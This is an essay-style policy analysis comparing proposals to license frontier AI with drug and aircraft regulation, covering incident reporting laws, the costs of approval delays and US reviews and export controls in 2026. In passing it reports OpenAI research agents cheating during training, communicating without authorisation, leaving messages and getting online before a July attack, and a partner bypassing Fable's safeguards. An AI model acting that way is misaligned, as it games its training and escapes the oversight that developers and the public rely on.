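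Khanna's proposal fits the July incident best. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. An inspector who visited before training could have examined the company's security but not this behaviour, which didn't exist yet. An inspector who saw only the finished model would have come too late to stop the behaviour from developing.

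Internal use continues for months, so it also needs repeated checks. METR designed its assessment to examine companies periodically, whether or not they were about to release anything. The pilot was voluntary, and any company could withdraw without the public finding out, so a legal duty to undergo such checks would be more reliable. California imposes a much weaker duty. According to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from the state's emergency services office (Cal OES), large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The developers do the assessments and write the summaries themselves.

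### Recalling a product and recalling a model

After approving a drug, the FDA can require new warnings on the label or take the drug off the market. An aircraft maker needs approval to change a certified design, and another firm needs its own supplemental certificate to make a major modification. If the FAA finds a dangerous fault in aircraft already flying, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect or repair them. A panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight on 5 January 2024. The next day, the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft of that type until their operators had inspected them. Such orders work because officials know which aircraft exist and who operates them.

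A developer that keeps its model's weights private can act even faster. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become excessively flattering. The company withdrew the update within days, without having to recall a physical product. But it had also been able to change a product used by hundreds of millions of people without asking a regulator. Approval of a hosted model would therefore need rules on which updates require new tests and which ones the developer only has to record. The rules would have to let developers fix urgent faults at once, since a fault could keep causing harm while its fix waited months for approval.

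Published weights are in one way more like an approved drug than a hosted model is, because the file stays as it was tested. Researchers can examine it years later, whereas a company may replace or retire a hosted model. But anyone who downloads the file can alter it and share the altered version. The regulator could order the original developer and the main download sites to withdraw the file, but would have no register of the remaining copies, and an order to repair those copies would work only if users chose to obey.

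A regulator can therefore prevent widespread access only until the weights are released, and a test before release should assume that users will remove the safeguards. OpenAI expects other models, including openly available ones, to match the abilities of the July agents soon. If OpenAI is right, checks at the leading companies will give other people time to prepare but won't keep those abilities rare.

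### Promises to study a product later

A regulator that doubts its evidence can approve a product on condition that the company keeps studying it. For drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 31% of their 85 commitments five years later, according to the 2014 study by Moore and Furberg that Carpenter and Ezell quote. They had submitted another 8 studies for review, leaving 51 commitments (60%) neither fulfilled nor submitted.

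Some of those studies may have had later deadlines, so the 31% doesn't prove that companies broke the other promises. But it is a reason to be wary of approving an AI model before collecting the important evidence. A company has less reason to pay for a study that might harm sales once it has approval. Five years is also far longer than most frontier models stay in use. A regulator could give developers a stronger reason to keep such promises by refusing to consider their next model until they had finished the studies they owed on the last one.

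### Reports of harm and accident investigations

Post-market surveillance means collecting evidence on a product's harms after it has gone on sale. For drugs, it relies heavily on adverse-event reports, in which doctors and patients tell the FDA or the company about suspected reactions. The company must pass serious, unexpected ones on to the FDA within 15 days. Suppose liver failure appears in 20 of 1,000 reports about a new drug but in only 2 of 1,000 reports about other drugs. The tenfold difference is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how often the drug causes liver failure, because most patients never send a report and officials don't know how many had the reaction.

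The method works best for unusual harms and is much worse at detecting a rise in common ones, such as heart attacks among older patients. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

Carpenter and Ezell report that a US advisory committee on AI has called for an adverse-event system for AI too. Such a system could help with harms that users notice, such as dangerous medical advice. But the FDA also gets help from doctors, insurers and whistleblowers, whom the AI Now Institute describes as a second line of defence when the agency's own review has been too lax. AI has few equivalents, and someone who uses a model to plan an attack won't report it.

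Accident investigation examines a single event in depth. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board does this for aviation. It is separate from the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. Airliners must carry flight recorders, which collect much of the evidence before anyone knows it will be needed.

METR called for something similar after the July attack, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers would establish how the models behaved and whether particular training encouraged it. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

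The actual investigation was much smaller. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

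That omission mattered because OpenAI could have acted earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. One of its teams had noticed an agent leaving messages and getting online in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand the significance. The public knows this because OpenAI published it, whereas an aviation investigator could have demanded the records.

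### What the reporting laws require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to CalMatters (2025), developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they believe there is an imminent threat of death or injury. KQED says the duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Deceptive behaviour by a model can also count as a reportable incident, unless it happens during an evaluation designed to provoke it.

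A state official told legislators in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Later that month, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the state to expand the law's safeguards. The company has also said it is "past time" to define standards for disclosing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

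In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the code of practice, a first report is due within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harms. The cybersecurity category seems to include an attack like the one in July. It is less clear how the rules apply to a research model its developer never intended to sell.

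New York's law is due to take effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline. Singer and colleagues say in *Trust but Verify* that California's law inspired it. The shorter deadline won't help if New York officials also decide that such an attack falls below the threshold.

Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later rules. Reports could show regulators which failures to test for next. But the state keeps individual reports confidential, and *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that the public gets only an anonymized annual summary. Outside researchers will learn little from it about why a safeguard failed. The law also requires a report mainly after serious harm, so evidence about the catastrophes that worry people most would come too late for the first victims.

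Reports of near misses would come sooner. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define incidents to include events that could have caused harm but didn't. If a rule combined that definition with California's 15-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' internet access by about 10 June, a month before the attack. Officials would then have needed enough expertise to recognise a danger that OpenAI's security leaders missed in early July.

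## The costs of requiring approval before release

Requiring approval before release can keep a useful model from everyone for weeks or years, whereas a duty to report incidents leaves the model on sale while officials read the reports. Critics of an "FDA for AI" base much of their case on the benefits lost to such delays. Economists have been trying to measure that loss for drugs since the early 1970s.

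### The two errors of a veto

A regulator with a veto can approve a harmful product, or it can refuse or delay a beneficial one. Demanding more evidence makes harmful approvals rarer but causes more beneficial products to be refused or delayed, and only a better test reduces both errors.

People blame regulators mostly for approving harmful products, and less for delaying good ones. When an approved drug causes heart attacks, the victims can be identified and hire lawyers, and Congress holds hearings. When the FDA takes an extra year over a drug that prevents heart attacks, some patients die whom the drug would have saved, but nobody can identify them. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against licensing, calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard" and argues that the lopsided blame makes the FDA too cautious. Congress extended the agency's powers after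 drug disasters, which fits this argument.

Regulators can also be blamed for delays. In 1988, more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters for access to experimental treatments, and the agency later opened faster routes for serious diseases. The protesters knew they were ill and what they were waiting for. An AI developer also knows what it loses from a delay and has lobbyists to complain about it, but the future victims of an attack don't know who they are. An AI regulator might therefore face more pressure to approve than the FDA does.

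Whether a review is worth the delay depends on both errors. Let p be the chance that a model would cause a catastrophe if released at once, s the share of such catastrophes that the review would prevent, and D the damage. Let b be the weekly benefit of having the new model rather than the old ones, and t the length of the review in weeks. The review is worthwhile if

p × s × D > b × t

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new model is worth an extra $100 million a week, and that a 30-day review would prevent half of all catastrophes, each costing $1 trillion. The delay costs about $430 million, so the review pays for itself if the chance that the model would cause a catastrophe without it is above roughly 1 in 1,200. If the tests would prevent only one catastrophe in 100, that chance has to be above about 4%. People may therefore disagree about delay because they disagree about how good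 the tests are.

### What delay has cost in medicine

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate in 1973, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. He studied the 1962 law that made companies prove a drug effective as well as safe. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier years to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole fall to it. He also found little sign that the law had kept out mainly bad drugs. He estimated that the law hurt patients on balance, as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines would have.

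However, the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness in the 1960s. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during that decade and about threefold in Britain. Regulation therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the American decline.

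Other critics, including Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins in 1975, questioned how Peltzman measured benefits. He judged drugs largely by how well their sales held up once doctors had used them, but a doctor can easily credit a useless drug with a recovery that would have happened anyway. After experts reviewed about 3,400 products from before the 1962 law for the FDA, the agency classed more than 1,000 as ineffective.

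In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000. In the same year Daniel Carpenter, who also co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, reported with two colleagues that drugs approved just before a deadline were several times as likely as others to leave the market later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed this finding. If both studies are roughly right, hiring reviewers is a fairly safe way to save time, but a hard deadline can make officials approve products they haven't finished checking.

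Out of Control attributes thousands of deaths each year to delays in approving beta blockers, a class of heart drug, but doesn't name the study behind the figure. The FDA approved the first of these drugs, propranolol, three years after it became available in Europe. It took years more to approve the drug for high blood pressure, although American doctors could prescribe it off-label in the meantime. The essay also puts the time from a drug's discovery to its registration at 10 to 15 years. Most of that time is spent on research and trials rather than review, and a careful company would run some of the trials even if approval weren't required.

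### The case against licensing AI

Neel Guha and colleagues argued in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023) that licensing may not be feasible. Experts have not agreed on how to measure whether a model is trustworthy, the scope of a licence tends to grow, and the goals of regulation, such as privacy and accuracy, can conflict. Limiting the licence to a few severe dangers would avoid most of these conflicts, but the lack of agreed tests would remain a strong objection.

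Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson made a libertarian case the same year, which Out of Control has since restated. One of its premises is that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment, because it could slow progress across the whole economy. But a patient without a treatment may have nothing, while a business waiting for a new model can still use the current one and loses only the improvement. Delaying a very large improvement would do substantial harm, but a model that much better would also most need testing.

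A regulator can also work faster when it has a reason to. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in 10 months and a priority review in 6. In December 2020 it authorised the first Covid vaccine three weeks after the application, having followed the trials from the start. But it had held up Covid tests early in the pandemic, so having an expedited route doesn't guarantee a quick decision.

The essay's next premise is that big companies can afford lawyers and long delays, while startups and universities can't. Supporters of licensing reply that a high computing threshold would exempt small developers, which can't afford such large training runs. A startup that built a product on a licensed model wouldn't need its own licence. This reply is good for now, but if training gets as cheap as *Certified Safe* expects, the regulator will have to raise the threshold or license many more developers.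 Large companies also disagree about whether regulation would help them. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking regulation through "fear-mongering", according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026). Other large companies have lobbied hard against even voluntary reviews.

A narrow scope does not help a developer that wants to publish the weights of a very capable model, because the regulator would have to judge the model without its safeguards. Even Fable would probably fail if judged that way. Licensing could therefore end the open release of frontier models, which would harm the researchers and small firms that rely on them. Supporters can fairly answer that nobody can recall published weights, which is a reason to accept this harm but does not reduce it.

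Out of Control also argues that a licence for software that produces speech sounds like an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning censorship in advance. American courts haven't settled the question. In 1999 a panel of appeals judges struck down export licensing for encryption code on that ground, but the court withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case. A law about whether a model can break into computers might survive a legal challenge more easily than one about the opinions it expresses.

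Finally, critics say that voluntary testing, common standards and lawsuits make required approval unnecessary. Lawsuits work poorly for the largest harms. If a company worth $200 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, its victims can recover at most a fifth of their losses, and those who died can't be compensated at all. The company also has too little reason to be careful, because it can't lose more than it has. Lawsuits may work well for smaller harms, and Carpenter and Ezell note that in many industries approval exists alongside liability and self-regulation.

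### A seven-week lead

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a composite measure of language models, for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

The table compares this with several reviews. The first three lengths come from the debate over a US executive order of June 2026, as described in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm BGR.

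| Review | Length | Equivalent in seven-week leads |
|---|---|---|
| What some industry officials wanted | 14 days | 0.3 |
| Signed US order | Up to 30 days | 0.6 |
| Rejected draft of the order | Up to 90 days | 1.8 |
| FDA review of a new drug, 2022 median | 11 months | About 7 |
| Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, 2012–2017 | Just over 5 years | About 38 |

If every leading developer undergoes a 30-day review, each release moves back by the same amount. The lead still changes hands about every seven weeks, and the public gets each model a month later. If only one developer waits, it loses 30 of its typical 49 days in the lead, and a model that would have led for less than 30 days never leads. A voluntary review therefore disadvantages the developers that agree to it.

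An 11-month review for every developer would also preserve their order in the race. But outsiders would be using models about 11 months old, roughly seven times the length of the leader's lead, while developers used much newer models internally, where those models can also do harm.

The 30 days may not delay a release if the developer would have spent them on its own final tests anyway. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that Sacks called the cut from 90 days "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases. He also said the order was meant only for models with a large jump in hacking ability. Some delay is useful for such models because selected companies can use them to find and repair weaknesses before criminals get access.

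Thirty days is probably enough for hacking tests, which testers can automate and repeat, but it is too short for a laboratory trial like the eight-week one by Hong and colleagues. A regulator that wanted that kind of evidence about biological weapons would need a longer review, or access to the model well before it was finished.

### The American reviews of 2026

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the government might allow the release of advanced models only after they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff soon played this down. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes the draft order that followed, which was voluntary and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. President Trump still cancelled the signing on 21 May, saying that the order "could have been a blocker". Mark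 Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks had each spoken to him in the hours before. This is some evidence that, with AI, complaints about delay can be louder than complaints about risk.

Trump signed a revised AI executive order on 2 June. It covers models that reach a threshold set by the National Security Agency on a classified benchmark, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Gary Marcus, who had asked the Senate for FDA-like checks in 2023, welcomed the order in *When dreams for AI sanity come true* as very much along those lines. He overstated the similarity, because the order gave nobody the power to fail a model. Hatheway (2026) had objected to an earlier version of the plan in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, arguing that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight.

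Ten days later, on 12 June, the government stopped two models by other means. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it shut out everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and that it is far from clear whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

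The government and Anthropic disagree about the danger. A partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies that partner as Amazon. Sacks said this method could make the model work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the demonstration found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argues that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. Both accounts are self-interested, and the government didn't publish its evidence.

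The Commerce Department let some approved American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls completely on 30 June. The suspension had lasted 18 days, more than a third of a typical lead. According to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

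The administration finalised its voluntary review framework by 3 August. It had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). When the campaign group Protect Democracy requested the records, the government sent 132 pages with nearly all the useful content blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

### How much of drug approval this includes

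| Feature | Drug approval | Voluntary framework of August | Export-control order of June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes | No | No |
| Reasons | The company gets them; the FDA publishes its analysis of approved drugs | No published duty to give any | No specific concern in the letter, according to Anthropic |
| Appeal | Within the agency and in court | No binding decision to appeal | Very limited |
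| Legal veto | Yes, under a statute | No | In effect yes, on an untested legal basis |

The lack of published criteria probably matters most. A developer can't prepare for a test it doesn't know about, and the public can't tell whether a pass means anything. Officials have good reason to hide the questions in a hacking test, but they could publish the list of dangers, the procedure and the names of the models reviewed without helping an attacker. Semafor suggests that another motive for secrecy may be that early access helps the government's own hacking operations. That would be a reason to let a civilian agency make the safety judgement.

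Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the government published neither its June order, nor the reason for it, nor its legal basis. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government stopped a dangerous product or mistakenly interrupted a useful one because of a minor flaw. A Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

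An appeal would protect developers against political favouritism. The Defense Department had already blacklisted Anthropic, and the government reportedly did not plan similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking skills. This doesn't prove that politics caused the order, but a court could normally ask for an explanation. The 2018 export-control law exempts such orders from the usual rules for challenging a federal agency in court, though a company can still bring constitutional claims.

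The United States therefore had a review that couldn't block a model, but it could use export controls to block one without a review. That power also makes the review less voluntary than it looks, because a developer that declines a request knows what happened to Anthropic. Export controls, like any recall, work quickly only on hosted models.

Anthropic and Rozenshtein both want Congress to replace this improvised power with a legal process. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, go further and propose a new expert agency. They also describe a draft bill that Anthropic privately shared with lawmakers. The bill would let developers pay their own evaluators, and would set such a high standard for blocking a dangerous model that critics doubted the government would ever block one. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it.
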